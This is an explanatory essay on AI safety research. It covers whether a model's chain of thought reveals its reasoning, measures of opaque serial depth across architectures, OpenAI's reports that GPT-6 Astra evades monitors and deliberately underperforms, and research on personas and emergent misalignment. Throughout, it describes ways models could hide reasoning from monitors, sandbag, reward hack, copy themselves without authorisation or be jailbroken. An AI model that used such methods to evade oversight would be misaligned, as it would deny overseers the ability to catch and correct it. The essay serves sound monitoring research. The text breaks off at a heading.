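A refusal is visible in a model's reply, but cheating on a test or deliberately doing badly on one often isn't, so researchers look for these in the chain of thought. They expect that a model has to work through a hard task in readable text, so reading that text shows much of what the model is doing.

Monitors, which are usually second models that check the first one's output for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, do far better when they can read the chain of thought, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by subverting the test, often shows up only there. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one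 of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

The text doesn't show everything. Models sometimes give reasons that didn't lead them to the answer, and they may not need written reasoning for easy questions. The expectation that the text will show how a model reached its answer applies to long reasoning, and is based on both experience and an argument about how transformers work.

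### Why a hard task should force reasoning into text

Korbak and co-authors made the argument in 2025. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind made it precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. The argument has three premises, which I will call limited depth, the text bottleneck and human meaning.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through them can do a vast number of calculations in parallel but only so many in sequence. Complexity theorists widely believe that planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions one after another under uncertainty, requires many sequential steps. If they are right, a model should struggle to plan far ahead in a single pass.

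A model can get more steps by running again, but the text is then a bottleneck. Attention lets each layer use what earlier layers computed for previous tokens, but never what later layers computed. Only the token the model writes carries a result from the last layers back to the first, so a long chain of steps has to go through the text.

Human meaning is the premise that the words in the chain of thought mean what they appear to mean. A model learns to write by predicting human writing, and it predicts best if it uses words as people do. Researchers can test the premise by paraphrasing the reasoning. If a model relied on a private code in its wording, a paraphrase that kept only the ordinary meaning would destroy the code, and the model would do worse. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from the system card of Anthropic's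 Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained a base model on the finished model's reasoning, once in the original wording and once paraphrased, and the two versions performed similarly. Without such training, paraphrasing moderately hurts performance, partly because it removes hedging words.

A 2025 stress test cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also supports the argument as a whole. Emmons and co-authors took tasks that a model could do only with a chain of thought and searched for prompts that would let it do them without alerting a monitor. The models struggled to complete the tasks and avoid detection at the same time.

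Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that some of the behaviour developers most want to catch seems to need a lot of step-by-step planning. Examples include a model setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, or behaving well in training to gain power later. If the model has to do that planning in text, a monitor has a chance to see it.

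### Counting the steps that nobody can read

To compare architectures, Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a measure from complexity theory. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Because many circuits can compute the same function f, the definition takes the shallowest:

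Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of weights, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could make a very long calculation count as a short one.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). The four units work in parallel, so the layer takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), for a total of 4. The output takes 1 step of multiplication and 2 of addition, so the network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, so depth grows slowly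 as a network gets wider or its text gets longer.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through a point people can read. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so a chain of thought of 50,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the opaque serial depth of a single run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

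A figure like 4,490 means little alone because it depends on how operations are counted. Sheffield and colleagues recalculated the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model, letting more count as one operation and packing the calculation more tightly. Their bound was 73 for each of its 22 layers with short-range attention and 79 for each of the 4 with long-range attention. The total for all the layers was 1,922, less than half the earlier bound for the same model. They recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

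Even the ratio between two models' depths has to be interpreted carefully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for a conventional Gemma 3 model with a similar number of active weights. They suggest that mixture-of-experts designs probably lower the depth, but much of the gap arises because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and the Gemma model had 48.

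### Depth in recurrent and looped models

For a recurrent network, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, because an unreadable path can run from each token's state to the next. On that basis a researcher might expect Mamba to be able to hide long reasoning in its state. Sheffield and colleagues point out that it mostly can't. Mamba's update equation can be written more simply as

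hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the layer's current input and not on the old state. Two updates in a row therefore collapse into one of the same form:

hₜ = (aₜ aₜ₋₁) hₜ₋₂ + (aₜ bₜ₋₁ + bₜ).

A circuit can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 tokens. This shortcut doesn't work for a network that transforms its old state in a more complicated way. Mamba's state is still unreadable, but the model's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. The open model Kimi-K3 uses a related recurrent design called Gated DeltaNets, and its extra depth is large enough that Sheffield and colleagues are somewhat worried.

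A looped transformer that repeats its whole stack of layers k times before each token has k times the depth. Two passes through 60 layers give the same depth as one pass through 120, but the looped design makes it easy to add many more passes. In one variant, layers at different depths share the stored activations that attention reads, so results from late layers can reach early layers without passing through a token. The depth then grows with every token the model writes.

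The table shows how depth grows for each design, where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text, R the number of reasoning steps and D the size of the activation vectors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Premise that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | none |
| Mamba | slightly more than a transformer's | limited depth, a little |
| Looped transformer | a transformer's × number of loops | limited depth |
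| Recurrent network with no shortcut | (L + T) × log D | text bottleneck |
| Diffusion model that passes on only tokens | about one run | none by this count, though the order of reasoning is harder to follow |
| Reasoning in vectors | R × L × (log T + log D) | text bottleneck |
| Unreadable long-term memory | no limit in these terms | text bottleneck and limited depth |

### Two standards for what counts as readable

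All of this depends on which points researchers mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that "readable" has no precise definition. They suggest judging a point by whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is stored there, and by what training pushed that point to do. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people should be readable. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems makes this less certain, because it also rewards text for being useful to the model.

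Sheffield and colleagues wanted a standard that a company could apply before it trains a model. They published a first version on Redwood's blog on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. For them a point counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Nearly everything it can output there got its meaning from that pretraining. This excludes raw vectors, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens.
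3. Developers haven't altered the model to treat the output as a different kind of data, for instance as an encoding of its own activations.

They add that training must not send error signals back through these points, because that would reshape the output into whatever helps the next run. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

The Redwood standard is stricter than Google DeepMind's about methods that pass on a blend of likely tokens instead of one chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count a blend as readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and a 2025 study found that only a few reasoning paths matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count every blended step as unreadable.

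Redwood's standard is more lenient about training, however, and still counts a chain of thought as readable if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know in advance whether training will garble the text. They also worry that a rule requiring clean English would tempt companies to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it less honest. Their number therefore measures how much unreadable reasoning an architecture allows, and researchers still have to test whether a particular model's text is informative.

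### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times or 1.1 times

DiffusionGemma, the model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, shows how much the choice of standard matters. Two things pass from each refinement step to the next. One is the current draft, which anyone can read. The other is a vector for each position, which Engels and colleagues (also at Google DeepMind) write as

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W_E.

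Here ℓ holds the model's scores for every token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, τ is a temperature that sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and W_E is the table of input vectors for the tokens. Each row of S is therefore an average of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. A row can hold several candidates for one position, and the alternatives don't appear in the draft.

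Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth for texts of 256,000 tokens. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the left-to-right model that matches DiffusionGemma, was 21,235. If the states between steps are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's 48 steps form a single opaque chain with a depth of 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If the states are readable, the chain breaks at every step, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The larger ratio is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would lower the ratio to somewhere between 7 and 10.

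To find out whether the states were readable, they limited what the vectors could carry. At every position and step, they kept only the most likely tokens and set the scores of all the others to one constant value, so that the kept tokens retained their probabilities. The altered model matched the original on programming, competition mathematics and difficult science questions, whether they kept the eight most likely tokens or every token with a probability above 3%. The model therefore doesn't need the other information in the vectors for these tasks.

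Engels and colleagues also tested whether the remaining tokens make sense to a reader. They ran 800 prompts from real users and compared the kept tokens with the finished text. With the 3% cutoff, even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens were the final word at that position, a nearby word, or something similar to one of these. The test was generous, because "nearby" meant up to ten positions either way and "similar" meant among the 50 closest tokens, so a token had around a thousand ways to match. When they kept the eight most likely tokens instead, many matched nothing in the later steps. By then one token usually has most of the probability and the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that these carry hidden reasoning.

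The ablation supports the 1.1 figure for the current model. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because its vectors are blends that pretraining never tied to human language. They welcome the work on reading the vectors but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow. They class the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, which pass on only tokens, as low-depth.

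The disagreement is less about DiffusionGemma than about whether a safety case can rest on measurements of the finished model or needs a guarantee from its design. Engels and colleagues concede much of the point. They say that their result depends on how the model was built and trained, including a component that keeps the vectors close to those of real tokens, and that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the states much more opaque.

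### Whether a monitor does as well

Depth measures what an architecture permits, so Engels and colleagues also tested what a monitor could learn from the text, using public tests by Guan and co-authors (2025). In some of these, researchers change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to infer the change from the reasoning. In others, every correct solution has to use one of a few known routes, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of one. In a further kind, the outcome of the task reveals what the model did. For example, if the model's code passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have subverted those tests.

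DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same. Several things complicate the comparison:

- Long replies run over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes the blocks in order. Much of its reasoning was therefore left to right anyway.
- Its chains of thought were shorter than Gemma's on every test. Guan and co-authors found longer ones easier to monitor, so this should have counted against DiffusionGemma, and the researchers had no way to set the length.
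- They dropped five of the prompt-changing tests because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change.
- On the one public test in which the outcome reveals misbehaviour, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the comparison can't show whether a monitor would catch it cheating.

The result is good evidence that a 26-billion-weight diffusion model can be as easy to follow as its left-to-right counterpart over long answers, but weaker evidence about reasoning inside a single block, where the two models differ most.

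### Reasoning that the finished text leaves out

In one of a series of case studies of single blocks, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. At step 3, the model was split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and its leading two-digit guess was 12. At step 4 it settled on 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning below the answer, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 (the squares of 21 to 28, leaving out 400 itself).

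The explanation shaped the answer above it, which can't happen in a left-to-right model. A reader can see from the drafts that the answer changed, but has to work out why from the order in which the other words settled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had anticipated this problem. A left-to-right chain of thought often includes the reasoning as well as its results, whereas two successive drafts with different answers contain only the results.

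The clearest case in which reading the output failed to reveal the reasoning was a number puzzle. Engels and colleagues asked for the next terms of a Fibonacci-like sequence, where each term depends on earlier ones, but told the model to write "Gold" wherever a number's last digit was 3. Calculating the later terms requires the 3, but the model isn't allowed to show it. DiffusionGemma often solved the puzzle by writing the 3 first, using it for the later terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those had settled, so that digit is missing from the finished text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do the task without a chain of thought.

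The method sometimes failed because the model had become too sure of the 3, which left "Gold" stuck as the second or third most likely token. Even so, the case shows that a researcher may need the intermediate drafts as well as the output. The drafts are readable, so researchers can still expect to see the reasoning by reading, as long as they read the drafts too and someone has saved every one.

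### Reasoning in vectors

Other designs leave no readable draft to save. COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, feeds the final vector from one run of the model back in as the input for the next, with no token in between. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that 1,000 such steps have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of one run. Abstract chain of thought, a 2026 method, keeps separate tokens but adds new ones that training never ties to any human word. A paraphrase test doesn't help there because the new tokens have no ordinary meaning to preserve.

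Methods such as CODI train a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors, and researchers can read some of these vectors. Engels and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 that decoded intermediate steps of latent reasoning with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation to see which words it would produce. Swapping activations between runs also changed the models' behaviour as expected, which suggests that the decoded steps helped determine their behaviour.

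These findings show that a researcher can recover particular steps, but not that a monitor would catch misbehaviour. CODI is also a favourable case, because its vectors begin as a compressed version of reasoning that the model could already write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that vectors trained only to help solve hard problems will be unreadable.

A model that reasons in vectors and text at the same time is a more awkward case. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, passes vectors as well as ordinary tokens from one forward pass to the next. The longest chain of calculation runs through the vectors, and the model doesn't have to put its conclusions into words. It can still write a fluent chain of thought, which a researcher experienced with transformers would naturally mistake for the full reasoning.

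Nobody knows whether frontier models will stop reasoning in text. Engels and colleagues describe pressures in both directions. A token discards most of what the model computed, which is a reason to pass on vectors instead. But pretraining makes models good at reasoning in language, and finding something better would probably take a lot more training.

### Memory that nobody can read

Continual learning can remove the limit on depth in a different way. Suppose an assistant stores activation vectors after each conversation and loads them at the start of the next. In each conversation it can do up to d steps of unreadable calculation, starting from the result it saved last time. After n conversations, an item in the memory may be the result of n × d steps, none of which passed through text, so neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues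 note that the number of uses would give a limit, but probably one too high to reassure anybody.

Today's assistants mostly store memory as text. This does not lengthen the chain of unreadable steps, because the chain restarts from zero each time the model reads the text. The chain also restarts when agents read each other's messages in ordinary language, whereas agents exchanging vectors would share one long unreadable chain.

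Learning in the weights falls between the two. Sheffield and colleagues don't count training between uses, even after release, because they regard it as a process outside the model's own reasoning. By that rule, the learning loops and scheduled retraining that companies now sell don't change depth. Sheffield and colleagues do count repeated weight updates within a single task, since these can carry unreadable results from one run to the next. Titans, the Google design with a memory module that keeps learning during use, would probably count.

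They worry most about designs in which developers train the model to make its own updates useful later, because that directly rewards storing unreadable reasoning. They worry less about slow loops, and they discuss a variant of the definition that would ignore memories the model reads and writes only once a day or once a week.

### GPT-6 Astra and the decline within present models

So far, the threat to the chain of thought has come from designs that differ from today's frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, suggests that the chain of thought can also weaken with little or no change in design.

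OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in certain sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and finds lower monitorability across most output lengths. According to the news site Forkast, the card's score for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

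OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and it infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the old expectation that a hard enough task should still force a model to write out its reasoning. However, the difficulty required is rising. Engels and colleagues cite work showing that recent large models do more of their reasoning within a single run, including on questions that require several facts in succession.

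The overview doesn't give a cause for the decline. In the week of the release, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for the looped transformer, and several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Rivals have a reason to copy it, because studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

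Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that reusing layers in a loop does not in itself suppress the visible chain of thought. It adds calculation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. A model that does more calculation per token may need to write fewer tokens of reasoning, but so may a bigger model. Some of the coverage overstated what looping does. Kahn, for example, writes that the final answer is the only readable output of a looped model.

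OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X to the report. Gizmodo notes that he co-authored the 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks monitoring could get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of ...". They don't say where he said this, but Tosea's web guide, *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, places it in the same reply to The Information.

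The statement rules out reasoning in vectors over thousands of steps, if it uses "depth" in the same sense as Sheffield and colleagues. But it allows a larger increase in depth than it first seems to. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and open models have barely grown deeper since GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual pace. They consider the cause of the decline unclear, but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

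Pachocki may also be right that the architecture isn't the main cause. A model can put its reasoning into words because it needs to, or because training left it with a tendency to do so. Limited depth guarantees only the need. Developers can weaken the tendency without changing the architecture, for example by training against misbehaviour that a monitor has found in the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues expect such pressures to do much more harm in models with high opaque depth, which could drop the incriminating words and still do the reasoning.

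The decline also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's favourable results for Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the monitors that raised those flags read the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress a similar limit on its measure of metagaming, which is reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored. The measure covers only metagaming that appears in the chain of thought, so a model that stopped writing about its graders would score better even if its behaviour stayed the same.

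## Persona without training on human writing

When researchers can't read a model's reasoning, or don't trust what they read, they often ask what sort of character the model is playing. They expect an assistant that answered ten questions carefully to answer the eleventh carefully too, and they grow suspicious of one that lied about something small, just as people do with each other. This works on language models because of the third premise, that a model learned to predict human writing before its developers trained it to be an assistant.

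### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, sets out the idea in full. To predict human writing well, a model has to predict what the people in a text will do, which depends on what they want and know. One example is a story that the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants it himself and gives her a lukewarm reference.

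Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate in this way. Pretraining teaches the model many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues don't claim this idea is original. They cite, among others, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who each published a version of it in 2022. Janus compared a language model to a simulator, which can run a scene full of people without being any of them.

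Since then researchers have looked for characters inside the network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers find these patterns much as they find a refusal direction, but they compare a model's activations when it is told to be evil with those when it is told to be kind. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations brings out the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, instructions, examples in the prompt and further training all move a model along the same vectors, which makes sense if they all select from characters the model already has.

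Lu and co-authors found a related direction in 2025, which they call the Assistant Axis. The assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same axis exists in models before any post-training.

The most direct evidence that pretraining text affects an assistant's persona comes from Tice and co-authors (2026). They found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded.

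### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and co-authors accidentally found what has become the main test case for the persona account. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

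*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, notes that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on equally insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

Other groups have since reproduced the effect many times. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) extended it to wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with 6,000 questions for each. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

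In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions from outside the training subject and sampled eight answers to each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that more than 40% of answers from the open model OLMo 3 7B were misaligned after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.

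The size of the effect is less stable than these figures suggest. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little training on good examples quickly undoes the damage, but most of that quick recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the replies.

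### Why a character would spread the damage

In the persona account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. The simplest version treats fine-tuning as an update on that evidence by Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Here x is the request, y is the reply and c is a possible character. P(c) is the weight the model gave that character beforehand, and P(y | x, c) is how likely that character would be to give that reply to the request.

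Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all answers and a competent, helpful one in only 1 in 50. A single insecure answer multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious programmer by 25. Malicious people also say hostile things about subjects other than code, so the shift also affects answers on other subjects. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, however, both programmers will supply it, so the multiplier is close to 1 and the reply is almost no evidence of character.

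Developers now use this deliberately in inoculation prompting, where they rewrite training requests to ask openly for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

The OpenAI team broke GPT-4o's activations down into features, components that each respond to a narrow range of inputs. The feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned models back close to normal.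 The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version goes somewhat too far. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message describing a coin toss, in which heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Although the model was completing the user's message rather than replying as the assistant, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such examples, the pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. Post-training had therefore affected more than the choice of character for the assistant's replies.

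### The case against evil personas

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that explanations based on evil personas explain little. They tested 12 combinations of open models and harmful datasets. Before fine-tuning, they ran 822 prompts from real users through each model and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average activations of the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned models' replies for evil from 0 to 100. Prompts further from the training data tended to receive less evil replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.

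That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest result. Still, the pattern appeared across many layers, and they could measure the distances before any harmful training.

They also found that the effect depended on format. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, emergent misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The misaligned models did not all share one direction for misalignment, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Removing the misalignment direction of a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its share of misaligned replies from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the same direction from a model trained on insecure code raised that model's share to 15.28%.

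The final experiment compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil or given eight examples of evil replies. If fine-tuning turned on a general evil character, all of these models should behave alike. The table gives the correlation between distance from the training data (insecure code) and evil.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
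| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Li and colleagues conclude that only the fine-tuned models show a clear trend. That is fair for the models as a group, but the instructed models average near zero (−0.082) because large values in opposite directions cancel out, and in Olmo the instructed and fine-tuned models look the same. The comparison is evidence against a single evil persona that behaves identically however it is elicited.

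It counts less against Marks and colleagues, who claim only that training makes the assistant more like a character who would give such replies. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice might be careless about health but otherwise ordinary. This flexibility is also a weakness, because it is easy to think of a suitable character after seeing the results. Li and colleagues' random additions are harder to explain in terms of character. When they added a few meaningless tokens to a question, the evil scores for that question had a spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Marks and colleagues would probably attribute this to faults in how a model portrays its character, as they do with other nonsense inputs that get past refusals.

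Both accounts rely on what the model learned in pretraining, but they differ in how much of that has to be human. Li and colleagues' rule uses distance in activation space, which researchers can measure in any pretrained network, including one that has never processed a word, whereas the persona account requires a model that has learned to represent characters. If human text disappeared from training, their rule would be the better starting guess, although they tested it only on language models and only with supervised fine-tuning.

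### The same text in another architecture

The persona account doesn't involve attention or left-to-right writing, so a state-space or diffusion model trained on the same text should learn the same characters, and training it on insecure code should damage it in the same way. No published study seems to have measured persona vectors or emergent misalignment in either kind of model, so the prediction rests on indirect evidence.

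Some of that evidence comes from *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), which compares four transformers with Mamba by measuring how often two models agree on which other input lies nearest to a given one. At the final layer, on one set of inputs, the transformers agreed with each other at an average rate of 0.388, and pairs that included Mamba agreed at 0.230. Even the Mamba pair with the lowest agreement was at least 35 times above chance. Three quarters of the way through the networks, the gap almost disappeared. Together with the harm probe that Bosco and Srinivasan transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, this suggests that training on similar text produces a similar arrangement of concepts. A researcher looking for persona vectors in Mamba should probably start before the last layer.

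A group could run the missing experiment at little cost by fine-tuning Falcon-Mamba on the same 6,000 coding examples and asking it the same questions. Among diffusion models, DiffusionGemma would be a weak test because it was converted from Gemma 4 and may have kept Gemma's characters. A diffusion model trained from scratch to fill in blanks would be a better test.

Marks and colleagues explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, by saying that once a reply opens with agreement, the model infers that the assistant is complying. In a diffusion model, later text can also affect what the model infers about the assistant's character. This fits the earlier finding that placing a refusal three quarters of the way through LLaDA's replies made them safer.

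### Adding reinforcement learning to human text

The premise is more likely to weaken gradually than to vanish at once, and it has already begun to weaken in frontier models. Developers are doing more reinforcement learning, and the more a model learns from scratch that way, the less the characters it learned in pretraining explain its behavior.

Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from scratch in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. They cite another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Their impression, which is not a measurement, is that the persona account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, a year in which post-training grew substantially. Li and colleagues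 also cite work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment after models learned to cheat on their tasks. So reinforcement learning at the scale of 2025 could still shift a model's character.

The first prediction to fail would probably be that bad behaviour comes with a recognisably bad motive. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. None of the personas would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would act as if it did.

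Marks and colleagues give a similar example about lying. Developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a character who knows about them and lies, which a probe for deception might catch. Or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. The user gets the same false answer either way, but in the second case the probe finds nothing.

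They expect the persona account to fit least well on tasks that no human character could do, such as reading genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. The same model might still behave very much like a person in ordinary conversation, so a researcher who tested it only by talking to it would get a misleading picture.

### Mostly synthetic text

A developer could also train a model mainly on text written by earlier models. Most of the speakers in that text would be assistants, and the new model would learn about human characters mostly through the earlier models' writing. Marks and colleagues think that information about previous chatbots already influences the personas of current ones. Asking which earlier model would write a given text would become more useful than asking what sort of person would write it, so knowledge of the older models' quirks would help more and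 knowledge of human psychology would help less.

It is hard to say what would happen to emergent misalignment. If it comes from villains in the pretraining text, as Vetter and colleagues' search suggests, harmful fine-tuning might be less likely to bring out a villainous character in a model trained without them. But that model might also understand villainy less well, and so be worse at recognising it in a user. Tice and co-authors showed only that changing the portrayal of AI in a mostly ordinary corpus changes the assistant. No one seems to have tried removing most of the human characters from a corpus.

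Synthetic text could also make alignment easier. Marks and colleagues want developers to write stories about admirable AI, because fiction has so many bad examples, such as HAL 9000. They also want assistants to have traits that human characters rarely show, such as comfort with being switched off. Someone has to write those characters, and a developer who controls the training corpus can easily add them.

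### No human text at all

In 2017 Silver and co-authors trained networks to superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go, starting from random weights and using no human examples. Such a network pursues a win very effectively but has no characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues accept that its goal-seeking can't come from a persona.

The persona intuition would not apply to a more general system trained this way. Researchers could not infer one vice from another, because the link between writing insecure code and hating people exists only in human examples. Stories about AI would not influence the system either. The technique for measuring personas would also fail. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts persona vectors from partly trained models, but its method starts with text in which the model shows the trait, so it works only once the model can write fluently.

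A system trained on video would fall somewhere in between. It would see people helping and hurting each other but have much less access to what they think and intend. How much character a model can pick up from watching people is an open question.

### Byrnes's argument that the kindness is borrowed

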